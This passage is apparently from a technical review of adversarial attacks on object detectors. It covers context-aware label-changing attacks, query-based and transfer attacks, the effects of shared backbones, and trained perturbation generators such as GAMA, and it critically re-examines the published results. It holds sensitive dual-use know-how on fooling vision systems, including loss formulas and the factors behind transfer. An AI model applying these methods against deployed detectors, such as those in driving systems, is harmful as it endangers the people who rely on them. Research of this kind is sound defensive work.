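Bao and colleagues ran the requests on 3,792 COCO images, with Faster R-CNN as the white-box detector and DETR as the unseen one. An attack again counts toward the fooling rate only if the detector gives the victim the target label and the list of detected objects passes the co-occurrence test of Cai and colleagues. The evaluation can also include three stricter criteria. The placement test requires the victims' average mixture score to be above 0.02. The count test requires the right number of objects of the target class. The layout test requires at least one training image in which more than half of the objects match detections in both label and position.

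The table gives white-box success rates for the hardest labels with a perturbation budget of 30. For the second and third requests, the other methods choose their victims at random.

| Attack plan | Named victim: fooling rate | Named victim: fooling rate and layout | Unspecified victim: fooling rate and placement | Two objects: fooling rate, placement and count | Two objects: count and layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
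| Only the victims change | 64% | 11% | 31% | 35% | 10% |
| Random labels for the rest | 45% | 6% | 22% | 27% | 8% |
| Same label for every object | 89% | 18% | 45% | 14% | 11% |
| Co-occurrence planner | 86% | 9% | 44% | 17% | 2% |
| GLOW | 85% | 20% | 64% | 48% | 13% |

When GLOW's attacks were transferred to DETR without queries, the rates were 21, 2, 17, 2 and 1 per cent, in the same order. Attacks requesting two objects passed the combined test of victims, placement and count in 48 per cent of white-box attempts and 2 per cent of transferred ones.

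The 85 and 48 per cent figures were obtained under different conditions, so the gap between them should not be read as the effect of adding a second object. For the 85 per cent figure, someone else names the victim and there is no test of placement or count, whereas for the 48 per cent figure, GLOW picks the victims best suited to its attack but has to pass both tests. The choice of test matters a great deal, since the figure for a single named victim falls from 85 to 20 per cent when the layout also has to be plausible.

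The request for an unspecified victim is a closer comparison, because GLOW also chooses the victim there and has to pass the placement test. Its success rate falls from 64 per cent with one object to 48 per cent with two. If the two changes were independent and equally hard, the rate would be 0.64², or 41 per cent, even before the count test. The changes therefore seem to succeed together somewhat more often than independent ones would. On DETR, the rate falls from 17 to 2 per cent, close to the 3 per cent expected if the changes were independent.

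Even this comparison is flawed, because the attack that changes only its victims does slightly better with two objects than with one (35 per cent compared with 31). This is probably because the placement test uses an average. A victim with a mixture score of 0.001 fails alone but passes when paired with one that scores 0.05, because their average is 0.026. Turning two objects into the target class also leaves fewer original labels to clash with it.

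The budget matters more when an attack has to change two objects. Bao and colleagues report that, with a budget of 10, GLOW succeeded in 35 per cent of attempts with one unspecified victim and 21 per cent with two objects. Raising the budget to 30 multiplied the first rate by 1.8 and the second by 2.3. This would be expected if both changes have to succeed, since any improvement in the odds of a single change would apply to both.

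The PASCAL VOC results suggest that changing extra labels can make an attack less likely to succeed. In an attack that used Faster R-CNN and YOLO together with a budget of 30, changing only the named victim succeeded in 67 per cent of attempts with the hardest labels. GLOW reached 61 per cent, the same-label attack 52 and the co-occurrence planner 46. The victim-only attack did best although it did nothing to help the scene pass the co-occurrence test. Against Faster R-CNN alone, all four succeeded in 92 to 95 per cent of attempts. Extra label changes may lower the success rate only slightly when the attack has capacity to spare, but much more when it has to fool two detectors at once.

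### Giving every object the same label

The same-label attack can't produce a clashing pair of labels. It may also be easier to compute, because it doesn't push pixels shared by neighbouring objects towards different classes. On COCO with a budget of 30, it had the highest white-box fooling rate at all three levels of label difficulty, and on DETR it matched or beat GLOW and the planner.

A consistency test that accepts a street full of refrigerators is too weak to measure much about context. The fooling rate also can't show that a sophisticated attack plan justifies the extra effort. Bao and colleagues reach the same conclusion and use it to justify their layout test.

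The layout test is a modest improvement. It halves the planner's standing relative to the same-label attack, but GLOW beats that attack by only 2 points, 20 per cent to 18. Many COCO photographs show a group of similar objects, such as a herd of sheep or a shelf of books, and a same-label scene needs to resemble only one of these photographs. The count test is much stricter. The same-label attack falls to 14 per cent for two objects because it usually produces too many objects.

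The new tests also favour GLOW by design. When the victims aren't specified, GLOW picks them by their mixture scores, which the placement test also checks. It copies labels from the training image with the most similar layout, and the layout test checks for a similar training image. The placement test doesn't look very demanding, since random victims score 0.18 to 0.21 on average for the hardest labels, well above the 0.02 threshold, but a few high scores could account for that average.

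Bao and colleagues object that the same-label attack isn't a general method, because it can't be used when the attacker wants several different classes. That is true, but none of their own experiments involve that case.

### What people thought of the scenes

The human comparison depends less on GLOW's own scores. The three annotators saw pairs of results without knowing which method had produced them, and could answer that they were undecided. Bao and colleagues compared the methods in white-box and transfer settings. In one of these, the annotators preferred GLOW's COCO scenes to the planner's in 63 per cent of comparisons for a named victim, 76 per cent for an unspecified one and 78 per cent for two objects, and to the same-label attack's in 80, 83 and 81 per cent. On VOC they preferred GLOW to the planner in 57 to 70 per cent of cases and to the same-label attack in 68 to 80 per cent.

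People therefore saw a large difference between GLOW and the same-label attack, but the layout test showed almost none. This makes the human study the best evidence that copying a real layout produces more believable scenes, even though it had few annotators. The reference photograph beside each pair may have favored GLOW, because it was the COCO image with the most similar layout.

In the transfer setting, GLOW's COCO scenes still beat those of the planner and the same-label attack, but the annotators preferred the attack that changes only the victim objects to GLOW in 52 to 58 per cent of comparisons. The annotators judged whether a scene was plausible, not whether the attack had worked, so an attack with no effect would have scored very well. Most transferred attacks fail and leave the scene largely unchanged, so this result is to be expected.

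### Searching for two objectives at once

An attacker can also affect many objects without choosing a label for any of them. Liang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection*, try to reduce correct detections and increase false ones at the same time. When an attack suppresses one box, a neighbouring box often takes its place, and they argue that false detections help block these replacements.

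Each goal has its own loss, based on a gap: a box's highest score for any other label minus its score for the current label. If a correct "dog" box scores 0.7 for dog and at most 0.2 for anything else, the gap is −0.5, and the attack tries to raise it above zero so that the label changes. For a false detection, the attack tries to keep the gap negative so that the false label stays.

The goals of removing correct detections and creating false ones can conflict, so there may be no single best perturbation. Suppose perturbation A leaves two correct detections and produces ten false ones, B leaves one and produces six, and C leaves three and produces eight. A is better than C on both counts, but neither A nor B is better than the other on both. A solution is called Pareto-optimal if no other solution beats it on both counts. Liang and colleagues present their method as a search for such solutions,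 but they add the two losses with fixed weights of 0.5 each, which sets the trade-off in advance.

The attacker can't compute gradients on the target detector but can query it up to 4,000 times per image and see its scores. An image has more than two million values to adjust, too many for an ordinary genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters the best candidates. The search therefore starts from two perturbations computed on other detectors, Faster R-CNN and SSD. It then selects small random patches, divides each into four parts and improves the parts separately. The perturbation budget is 0.05 of the pixel range, or about 13 on the usual 0–255 scale.

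Averaged over six detectors, the method lowered mAP about 12 points further than PRFA, an earlier query-based attack, and needed about 1,000 fewer queries per image. (The abstract's wording, "about 1000 times", reads like a thousandfold saving.) Only part of the gain comes from pursuing two goals. When Liang and colleagues changed only PRFA's objective, mAP fell from 31 to 27 on the detector GFL and from 31 to 28 on YOLOX. The full method lowered it to 16 on GFL and 23 on YOLOX, so the starting perturbations and the search procedure account for most of the improvement on both.

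Li and colleagues later ran a comparison that makes the queries look less necessary. They combined perturbations computed on three versions of Faster R-CNN and sent them to the same detectors without any queries:

| Detector | Clean mAP | PRFA | Liang and colleagues | Li and colleagues, no queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATSS | 54 | 20 | 4 | 3.8 |
| FCOS | 54 | 23 | 15 | 8.8 |
| GFL | 59 | 31 | 16 | 15.6 |
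| DetectoRS | 61 | 41 | 28 | 17.5 |

A perturbation from a single Faster R-CNN did less well, leaving GFL at 34.2, so much of the strength comes from combining the three.

None of these attacks has to succeed on every object, and all of them can lower mAP without producing any particular label. Forcing a chosen label through queries is much harder. In *Out-of-the-box* (2025), which compares query-based attacks under a very tight L2 budget, five methods removed a detection in 1.9 to 4.4 per cent of attempts and changed its label in at most 0.6 per cent. If two label changes each had an independent 0.6 per cent chance of success, both would succeed about once in 28,000 attempts. Later evolutionary work has mostly kept to the easier goal of removing detections. *Generating Minimalist Adversarial Perturbations to Test Object-Detection Models* (2024), for example, balances several measures in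 its search but aims only to stop the detector from finding the objects.

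## Why context-aware perturbations transfer to other detectors

Attackers can rarely force a chosen label onto an unseen detector with queries alone, so they usually have to compute the perturbation on a surrogate and rely on transfer. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* proposes that perturbations transfer better when they also change the context, because detectors trained on similar photographs learn similar relations between objects. If a nearby chair raises the score for "table" in one detector, it should do so in another, so a false chair should make a false table more likely on both.

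For this to work, the helper object must also transfer in at least some images. Suppose a false table transfers in 25 per cent of images on its own, and in 45 per cent of those where the unseen detector also reports the false chair. If the chair transfers in 30 per cent of images, the overall rate for the table is 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 45, or 31 per cent. The 20-point effect would then raise the overall rate by only 6 points, so a small gain doesn't by itself refute the hypothesis.

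The correlation of 0.90 between the co-occurrence rows of VOC and COCO is weaker support than it looks, because it compares two collections of photographs and doesn't measure what a detector has learned from them. It also has little relevance to the paper's experiments, since all eight detectors were trained on the same COCO images, even for the VOC tests. The experiments therefore don't test whether learned relations carry over between detectors with different training data.

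### Results on six unseen detectors

*Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* generates perturbations with two surrogates, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and tests them on six unseen detectors: RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN, FoveaBox, FreeAnchor, DETR and Deformable DETR. It uses 500 images with two to six objects from each dataset, and the target label is a random class absent from the image. Success again depends only on whether the victim detector predicts the target label.

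The paper compares three attacks. One changes only the victim, another adds helpers with random labels and positions, and the third chooses the helpers from the scene statistics. Averaged over the six unseen detectors, the success rates are:

| Dataset and perturbation budget | Victim only | Random helpers | Context-chosen helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 10 | 17.6% | 26.7% | 29.2% |
| VOC, 20 | 28.9% | 40.3% | 45.7% |
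| VOC, 30 | 34.5% | 45.8% | 51.0% |
| COCO, 10 | 10.5% | 13.9% | 17.6% |
| COCO, 20 | 18.6% | 27.9% | 30.4% |
| COCO, 30 | 21.8% | 31.4% | 34.9% |

With a budget of 20, context-chosen helpers raise the VOC rate by 16.8 points over the victim-only attack, but random helpers provide 11.4 of those points. On COCO, random helpers provide 9.3 of the 11.8 points. Across the six rows, they account for between half and four fifths of the gain. The paper's headline improvement of more than 10 points therefore comes mostly from adding helpers rather than from using context to choose them.

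The scene statistics add 3.8 points on average. This advantage is small but consistent, with context-chosen helpers beating random ones in 34 of the 36 per-detector comparisons. The two exceptions are DETR on COCO with a budget of 20, where the difference is a single image, and FreeAnchor on COCO with a budget of 30.

Even these 3.8 points may not come from relations between different kinds of object. On VOC, a draw from the co-occurrence matrix repeats the target label about 36 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a uniform draw from the 20 classes. Some of the paper's successes on COCO also repeat the target label. A stop sign becomes a donut with the help of another false donut, and a car becomes a cow after the attack adds a few more cows. Two nearby objects with the same false label may be easier to produce because both require changing their shared features in the same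 direction. The random helpers also differ from the chosen ones in position as well as label, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels.

With a budget of 20, context-chosen helpers beat random ones by 3.8 points on VOC and 3.7 on COCO when the attack is tested on the two surrogates, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. On the unseen detectors, the differences are 5.4 and 2.5 points. The advantage on the surrogates is compatible with the hypothesis, because they should also respond to a plausible scene. But it is equally compatible with another explanation, that some sets of labels are easier to optimise and the resulting stronger perturbation transfers more often.

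### The number of attempts

The attack with helpers is sequential, and its first step changes only the victim. A caption in the paper's supplement describes the victim-only baseline as the case with no helpers allowed, which makes it identical to that first step. The baseline therefore appears to have had one attempt per image, while both attacks with helpers had up to six.

Extra attempts could easily produce the gain from random helpers. Six independent attempts, each with a 28.9 per cent chance of success, would succeed on 87 per cent of images. Random helpers reach only 40.3 per cent, so their attempts are far from independent. But the later attempts need to add very little to reach that rate, since about one and a half independent attempts would produce it. A fairer baseline would also give the victim-only attack six attempts, each from a different random starting perturbation.

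Both kinds of helper get the same maximum number of attempts, so this objection does not apply to the 3.8-point difference between them. That difference is therefore the paper's least confounded estimate of what context contributes.

Cai and colleagues later printed cumulative success rates for a similar sequential attack, with Faster R-CNN as the only surrogate. On RetinaNet, with a budget of 50, they are:

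| Attempts allowed | VOC success | New successes among remaining VOC images | COCO success | New successes among remaining COCO images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (victim only) | 29.8% | 29.8% | 27.0% | 27.0% |
| 2 | 35.8% | 8.5% | 34.2% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 48.0% | 19.0% | 37.8% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 55.4% | 14.2% | 40.6% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 10.3% | 42.8% | 3.7% |
| 6 | 61.8% | 4.5% | 45.0% | 3.8% |

The VOC rate doubles after five queries, but an attack succeeds only if the full list of labels also passes the co-occurrence test. An additional helper can turn a failure into a success by giving the attack another attempt, making the victim easier to relabel, or replacing a label that was inconsistent with the target.

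The columns for the remaining images help to tell these apart. If the later attempts were only repeated tries, their success rate should fall as the easier images drop out, and on COCO it does. On VOC, the rate more than doubles at the third attempt, likely because the co-occurrence test rejects more combinations there. Many images probably need two helpers before their labels pass the test. The same jump occurs on Faster R-CNN, the surrogate, where the cumulative rate rises from 60.0 to 64.4 and then to 77.6 per cent, so it can't be specific to transfer.

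### Comparisons with a single attempt

In the zero-query attacks of Cai and colleagues, the methods don't differ in number of attempts, so attempts can't explain the results. With the same budget of 50, a random consistent plan beat the victim-only attack by 19.5 points on VOC and 6.7 on COCO, averaged over the three unseen detectors. The co-occurrence test can explain this advantage, and a more lenient test would produce a smaller gain, as seen on COCO.

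Bao and colleagues also gave every attack a single attempt and required the labels to pass that test. They transferred the COCO perturbations from Faster R-CNN to DETR, and the VOC perturbations from Faster R-CNN and YOLO together to RetinaNet. The success rates for a named victim, with the hardest target labels and a budget of 30, were:

| Attack plan | COCO: surrogate | COCO: DETR | VOC: surrogates | VOC: RetinaNet |
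|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the victim changes | 64% | 8% | 67% | 13% |
| Random labels for the rest | 45% | 12% | 48% | 10% |
| Same label for every object | 89% | 21% | 52% | 10% |
| Co-occurrence planner | 86% | 18% | 46% | 8% |
| GLOW | 85% | 21% | 61% | 11% |

On COCO, the co-occurrence planner raises the transfer rate from 8 per cent with the victim-only attack to 18 per cent. On VOC, it lowers the rate from 13 to 8 per cent, a loss of about 25 images out of 500. This drop disappears when the target labels are closer to the scene. On VOC, both methods transfer at 19 per cent for labels of medium difficulty, and for the easiest labels the planner reaches 30 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the victim-only attack. On COCO, the planner has the higher rate at all three levels of difficulty.

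Anyone claiming that plausible scenes transfer better has to explain the results on both datasets. The cause of the reversal is unclear because the two experiments used different surrogates and unseen detectors as well as different images. On VOC, the planner also did 21 points worse than the victim-only attack on the surrogates, so its weaker results on the unseen detectors may not be due to poor transfer.

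The results for the random-label attack fit the hypothesis least well. On COCO, this attack succeeds much less often than the victim-only attack on the surrogate, but more often on DETR. Dividing each attack's DETR success rate by its surrogate rate gives 13 per cent for the victim-only attack, 21 for the planner, 24 for the same-label attack, 25 for GLOW and 27 for random labels. Every plan that relabels the whole scene retains more of its success than the victim-only attack does, and implausible labels retain at least as much as plausible ones.

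The test could explain part of this pattern. If DETR does not output a random helper label, that label can no longer clash with the target, so the transferred list may pass where the original failed. A victim-only attack leaves the neighbours' true labels in place, and DETR will usually output those labels, which then clash with the target. On VOC, the corresponding ratios for the hardest labels all lie between 17 and 21 per cent, so no plan has a clear advantage in transfer.

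The same-label attack does better than the co-occurrence planner on DETR, and also on RetinaNet at all three levels of difficulty. This is hard to reconcile with a strong role for co-occurrence, unless detectors also learn that objects with the same label appear together. That is plausible for sheep, but not for target labels that rarely appear in groups.

None of these three studies compares the plans with one attempt each and success measured only on the victim. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* measures success only on the victim but allows unequal numbers of attempts. The other two compare single attempts but mix transfer with the consistency test.

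### Several surrogates, or a better one

A perturbation computed on several detectors may transfer for reasons that have nothing to do with context. The ensemble attack in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* minimises a weighted sum of the surrogates' losses:

L = α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + … + α_N L_N

The weights α are positive and add up to 1. Suppose there are two surrogates with equal weights. One change to the image lowers the first detector's loss by 1.0 and raises the second's by 0.8, which reduces the weighted sum by 0.1. Another change lowers both losses by 0.4, which reduces the sum by 0.4. Minimising the sum therefore favours the second change, which is more likely to work on a third detector because it doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one network.

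Combining surrogates can make attacks that only lower mAP much stronger, as Li, Xu and colleagues found on the detector GFL. The evidence is less encouraging for attacks that aim for a chosen false label. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* and Cai and colleagues both report victim-only attacks on RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN and FoveaBox. With a perturbation budget of 20, the average success rate on VOC was 26.6 per cent using Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together as surrogates, and 31.9 per cent using Faster R-CNN alone. On COCO, the rates were 15.7 and 22.4 per cent.

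The single surrogate did better even though its attacks also had to pass the co-occurrence test. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the images and optimisation settings may differ. But adding YOLOv3 could plausibly reduce transfer, because the perturbation then has to fool two dissimilar networks within the same budget and may lose changes that might have worked on detectors resembling Faster R-CNN. The earlier paper mentions preliminary tests with other surrogates, in which context-aware attacks again beat the baseline, but gives no figures.

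Nguyen and colleagues re-tested this attack alongside EBAD, a method for ensembles of surrogates that Zikui Cai and others presented at CVPR in 2023. Both attacks used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates. With a budget of 10 and ten steps, the context-aware attack lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by 17 per cent of its clean score and YOLOv3's by 16 per cent, while EBAD lowered them by 23 and 20 per cent. These numbers don't measure transfer, because each detector under attack was also one of the surrogates. A second surrogate didn't help against a detector the attacker already had, since EBAD lowered YOLOv3's score by 22 per cent when it used YOLOv3 alone.

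The choice of a single surrogate can matter more than the choice of helpers. Cai and colleagues attacked RetinaNet with random consistent plans computed on either Faster R-CNN or Libra R-CNN. With a budget of 50 on VOC images, the fooling rate was 46.6 per cent using Faster R-CNN and 33.0 per cent using Libra R-CNN. Both surrogates are two-stage detectors with nearly the same accuracy, trained on the same COCO photographs. The relations between objects that they learned can hardly differ enough to explain a gap of 13.6 points.

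### Shared backbones

Two detectors can also respond alike because they compute similar features. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) provide a useful test in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, which is mainly about a defence that compares the outputs of different vision models. They attacked six object detectors, all fine-tuned on the driving dataset BDD100K, and ran each set of perturbed images through the other five. The attack took 40 steps with a perturbation budget of 16 and was designed only to make the output wrong.

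The detectors combine two designs, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, with different backbones. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are convolutional networks of the same type, with about 50 and 101 layers. Swin-T and PVT are transformers. The table gives the mAP on 1,000 images for three of the six attacks:

| Detector under test | Clean | Computed on Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Computed on RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | Computed on Faster R-CNN, Swin-T |
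|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 18.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 30.3 | 7.5 | 3.2 | 18.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 31.8 | 17.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 17.0 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-101 | 29.2 | 7.7 | 2.6 | 17.9 |
| RetinaNet, PVT | 29.8 | 12.8 | 7.5 | 18.4 |

A perturbation computed on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone lowers the score of RetinaNet with the same backbone to 2.2, which is 8 per cent of its clean score. Faster R-CNN keeps 25 per cent of its clean score with the deeper ResNet-101 backbone and 53 per cent with Swin-T. As Chen and colleagues conclude, sharing the backbone matters much more for transfer than sharing the detector design.

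All six detectors were fine-tuned on the same street scenes, so they had the same opportunity to learn which objects belong together, but perturbations don't transfer equally well between them. The result is weaker evidence about targeted attacks, because a perturbation that ruins one detector's features can ruin another's without producing the same labels. For example, the attack on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 also nearly destroyed the output of Mask R-CNN, a segmentation model with the same backbone, but it created far more false riders and motorcycles on Faster R-CNN than on Mask R-CNN.

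Shared backbones may well have influenced the results on contextual attacks. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* doesn't specify its backbones, but in Nguyen and colleagues' list of models used in such tests, Libra R-CNN, FoveaBox, FreeAnchor, DETR and Deformable DETR all have ResNet-50, which is also a common choice for Faster R-CNN. The attacker had no access to the unseen detectors' weights, but if the paper used these usual versions, most of those detectors shared a backbone design with one of the surrogates.

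### Transfer without any false scene

Li, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *TransRPN*, obtained strong transfer without choosing any labels. TransRPN attacks a region proposal network by making its intermediate features as different as possible from those of the clean image. The loss is the average cosine similarity between the two sets of features:

L = (1/k) Σᵢ (fᵢ · fᵢ′) / (‖fᵢ‖ ‖fᵢ′‖)

Here fᵢ and fᵢ′ are the features at layer i for the clean and the perturbed image, and the attack uses k = 3 layers. If a layer's features were (1, 0) and the perturbation changed them to (0, 1), the similarity would fall from 1 to 0. The loss has no terms for boxes, classes or co-occurrences.

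With at most 20 steps and a budget of 15, Li and colleagues compared this loss with one that lowers the confidence of correct proposals. Both attacks used a proposal network with a VGG-16 backbone, an older and simpler convolutional design. These are the mAP scores on 1,000 COCO images, converted to percentages:

| Detector under test | Clean | Confidence attack | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|
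| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 47 | 2 | 0 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 58 | 36 | 2 |
| SSD, ResNet-50 | 42 | 39 | 16 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 40 | 34 | 5 |

The two attacks work about equally well on the Faster R-CNN that shares the surrogate's backbone. On the other detectors, the confidence attack mostly fails, while the feature attack still works. Adding the confidence loss to the feature loss made transfer worse, leaving Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 at 8 instead of 2. Li and colleagues think that a loss on the final scores overfits the perturbation to one network's output layers, while intermediate features are more similar across detectors.

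A contextual attack uses a loss on the final output, but it changes that output for many objects. It may therefore disturb the features more thoroughly than a victim-only attack, which tries to keep all other detections unchanged. This could explain why, on average, random helpers improve transfer without making the scene more plausible. This explanation is speculation, because none of the papers on contextual attacks measures how far the features move.

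The TransRPN results also complicate the argument about backbones, because in one comparison the mismatched backbone was the better surrogate. A perturbation computed on a proposal network with ResNet-50 left SSD with ResNet-50 at 31, whereas one computed with VGG-16 left the same detector at 16. Li and colleagues suggest that ResNet's more complex connections make its gradients less general. Two networks with the same backbone design can also have quite different weights after training, so a shared design is only a rough guide to how similar their features are.

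### Convolutional and transformer detectors

In *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, context-chosen helpers beat random ones by 3.6 points on DETR, averaged over both datasets and all three budgets, compared with 3.8 points across all six detectors. If false scenes worked through learned relations, DETR might be expected to gain the most from plausible helpers, because its self-attention links distant objects directly. The largest gain, 5.2 points, was instead on Libra R-CNN, a convolutional detector closely related to one of the surrogates.

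The two transformer detectors also differ from each other. With context-chosen helpers and a budget of 20, the attack succeeded on 34.0 per cent of VOC images for DETR and 58.4 per cent for Deformable DETR. These were the lowest and highest rates among the six detectors. The same two had the lowest and highest rates on COCO, at 20.0 and 43.2 per cent. Using a transformer therefore doesn't by itself explain DETR's resistance to the attack.

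The backbone probably explains more. DETR and Deformable DETR usually have a convolutional backbone, so a perturbation that corrupts convolutional features can reach both. Chen and colleagues' Swin-T and PVT detectors have transformer backbones instead, and they kept about half of their clean scores or less when the perturbation came from Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50. But the two transformer backbones are also quite different from each other. A perturbation computed on the Swin-T detector left the PVT detector with a score of 18.4, almost the same as the convolutional detectors. This attack was also the weakest of the six when each was tested on its own surrogate, which may partly explain why it transferred poorly.

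### An experiment that would separate the causes

An experiment could isolate the effect of context by giving every plan one attempt from the same starting perturbation and counting only whether the unseen detector gives the victim the target label. It would measure separately whether the full list looks plausible. One plan would leave the other objects alone. The other three would relabel the same number of helpers, one with random labels, one with the target label, and one with plausible labels from other classes. If plausible labels worked better than random or target labels, the advantage could not come from extra attempts, extra changes or a more lenient test.

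A harder test varies what the unseen detector has learned. Two copies of one detector, with the same backbone and starting weights, could be trained on the same objects, one using ordinary photographs and the other using images with the objects pasted into unrelated scenes, as in the experiment by Saha and colleagues. If learned relations between objects cause the transfer, the first copy should detect a false table more often when the attack adds false chairs than when it adds random helper objects, and this difference should be smaller or absent on the second copy. If shared features cause the transfer, the difference should be about the same on both copies. The second copy would probably be less accurate, so attack plans should be compared within each copy rather than by overall success rates across copies. Repeating the test with a surrogate that has a different backbone would show how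 much of the remaining transfer depends on similar features.

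## Networks trained to generate perturbations

Attacks such as GLOW optimise a new perturbation for every image, whereas a trained generator produces one in a single pass. In *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) timed both approaches with the image classifier Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Their generator took about 15 milliseconds per image, compared with about 130 for a ten-step gradient attack and about 3,900 for a 300-step attack.

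Researchers have developed generators mainly to attack image classifiers. A group at the University of California, Riverside, including several of the researchers behind the context-aware attacks, trained two generators on scenes with several objects. They also tested one, GAMA, against detectors.

### The training loop

The attacker freezes the surrogate's weights and trains only the generator. Each round of training has four steps:

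1. Draw a batch of images and a random target label for each.
2. Run each image and its label through the generator, which outputs a perturbation within the budget.
3. Add the perturbation to the image and run the result through the surrogate.
4. Compute the loss and adjust the generator's weights to reduce it.

Yang and colleagues write the general objective as

min over θ of E [ CE( f(x + G_θ(x, c)), c ) ], with no pixel value changing by more than ε

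Here G_θ is the generator with weights θ, f is the surrogate, c is the target label, and E is the average over images and labels. CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives to c. A generator for a single label keeps c fixed. An untargeted generator has no c, and its loss pushes the surrogate's output or features away from those of the clean image.

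To stay within the budget, some generators clip any value that is too large. Yang and colleagues instead compute each change as ε · tanh(v), where v is the generator's raw output. With a budget of 16, a raw output of 0.5 becomes a change of 7.4 and a raw output of 3 becomes 15.9. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, the perturbation can't exceed the budget, and the generator still gets a small gradient to learn from when its raw outputs are large.

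Yang and colleagues think a generator's perturbations transfer better than those from projected gradient descent because the generator has to find changes that work on thousands of images, while projected gradient descent can exploit any quirk of one image and one network. Their generator had in effect learned to draw features of the target class. When they scaled 1,000 of its perturbations to the full pixel range and fed them to other classifiers without the photographs, three unseen classifiers gave the target label an average confidence of 0.35 to 0.46, compared with less than 0.01 for perturbations from a gradient attack.

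Training takes fairly little compute. GAMA took about an hour on PASCAL VOC and ten hours on COCO with one consumer graphics card. If a generator saves 115 milliseconds per image over a ten-step attack, the time saved makes up for an hour of training after about 31,000 images, or after about 900 when compared with the 300-step attack. These are rough estimates, since the timings come from different networks and possibly different hardware.

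### GAMA and the use of CLIP

*GAMA* (Aich, Ta and colleagues, 2022) used as surrogates multi-label classifiers, which can assign several classes to one image. These were VGG19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, trained on VOC or COCO. The attack is untargeted and has a budget of 10.

GAMA gets its information about context from CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million images paired with text. CLIP turns a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar embeddings to a picture and a sentence that describes it. Before training, the attacker writes a sentence such as "a photo depicts cat and dog" for every pair of classes that share at least one training image. For each image, GAMA draws some of these sentences at random and picks the one that fits the image worst. For a photograph of a sofa and a bottle, this might be "a photo depicts car and bicycle".

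The loss is the sum of three terms:

- L_surr = cos(z, z′)
- L_img = −‖p − z′‖² / K
- L_txt = ( ‖z′ − q‖² + max(0, 1 − ‖z′ − z‖) ) / K

The surrogate's features are z for the clean image and z′ for the perturbed one. CLIP's embeddings are p for the clean image and q for the ill-fitting sentence. Each vector has K = 512 values and is scaled to length 1. The loss moves z′ away from z and p and towards q.

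Suppose z and q each have two values instead of 512, with z = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1). Before the attack, z′ equals z. Its squared distance from q is 2, and it falls short of the required distance from z by 1, so L_txt is 2 + 1 = 3 before the division by K. If the perturbation changes z′ to (0, 1), both parts of L_txt become zero.

A weakness of this method is that z′ and q come from different networks. Aich and colleagues choose a surrogate layer with as many values as CLIP's embedding, but the 40th value in one needn't mean the same as the 40th in the other. Moving z′ towards the embedding of "car and bicycle" therefore doesn't necessarily make the surrogate recognize a car or a bicycle, and the sentence may serve only as a distant point to move towards. Adding L_img and then L_txt made the attack stronger in their tests, but they didn't test random vectors in place of the sentence embeddings.

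### GAMA's results on classifiers

Aich and colleagues compared GAMA with four generators designed for pictures of a single object, which they retrained on the same scenes as GAMA. GAP and CDA use losses on the classifier's output, while TAP and BIA push apart the features in a manually chosen middle layer. On multi-label classifiers, GAMA lowered the score by about 13 points more than the closest competitor on VOC and about 4.5 points more on COCO.

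The generators were also tested on six ImageNet classifiers, which give one label per image and have an average accuracy of 73.8 per cent on clean images. When trained on VOC with VGG19 as the surrogate, GAMA reduced average accuracy to 19.6 per cent and BIA reduced it to 35.8 per cent. When trained on COCO with the same surrogate, TAP was more effective than GAMA, reducing accuracy to 17.1 per cent compared with 19.8 per cent.

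Much of GAMA's lead seems to depend on the version of CLIP. In the supplement, GAMA cut the ImageNet classifiers' accuracy to 33 to 34 per cent with three of the four other versions, barely below the figure for BIA, and to 25 per cent with the fourth. (The supplement gives ResNet-152 as the surrogate for this comparison, but the row for GAMA's usual version of CLIP repeats the main results for VGG19.) If GAMA worked because CLIP encodes which objects belong together, the choice of version should matter less.

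TAP and BIA may also have been at a disadvantage. They bring ImageNet accuracy close to zero when they train on ImageNet, but their hand-picked layers may suit other datasets less well, as Aich and colleagues suspect. Aich and colleagues call a search for better layers impractical, yet they estimate that it would take about five training runs per surrogate, or about five hours on VOC.

Using all three surrogates together didn't help either. The multi-label score was 43.6 on VOC, compared with 32.7 for VGG19 alone, and 23.3 on COCO, compared with 14.3 for DenseNet-169 alone. Adding a second surrogate also brought no clear benefit in the targeted attacks on detectors.

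### GAMA's results on detectors

GAMA never uses a detector in training. Aich and colleagues nevertheless ran its perturbed images through four COCO detectors: Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet, DETR and Deformable DETR. Their average mAP on clean images, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, is 59.4. Under attack, the averages were:

| Training images and surrogate | GAP | CDA | TAP | BIA | GAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
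| VOC, VGG19 | 39.9 | 24.4 | 32.9 | 29.9 | 17.0 |
| VOC, ResNet-152 | 38.0 | 27.9 | 34.6 | 26.4 | 12.1 |
| COCO, VGG19 | 31.1 | 32.7 | 11.3 | 22.3 | 18.7 |
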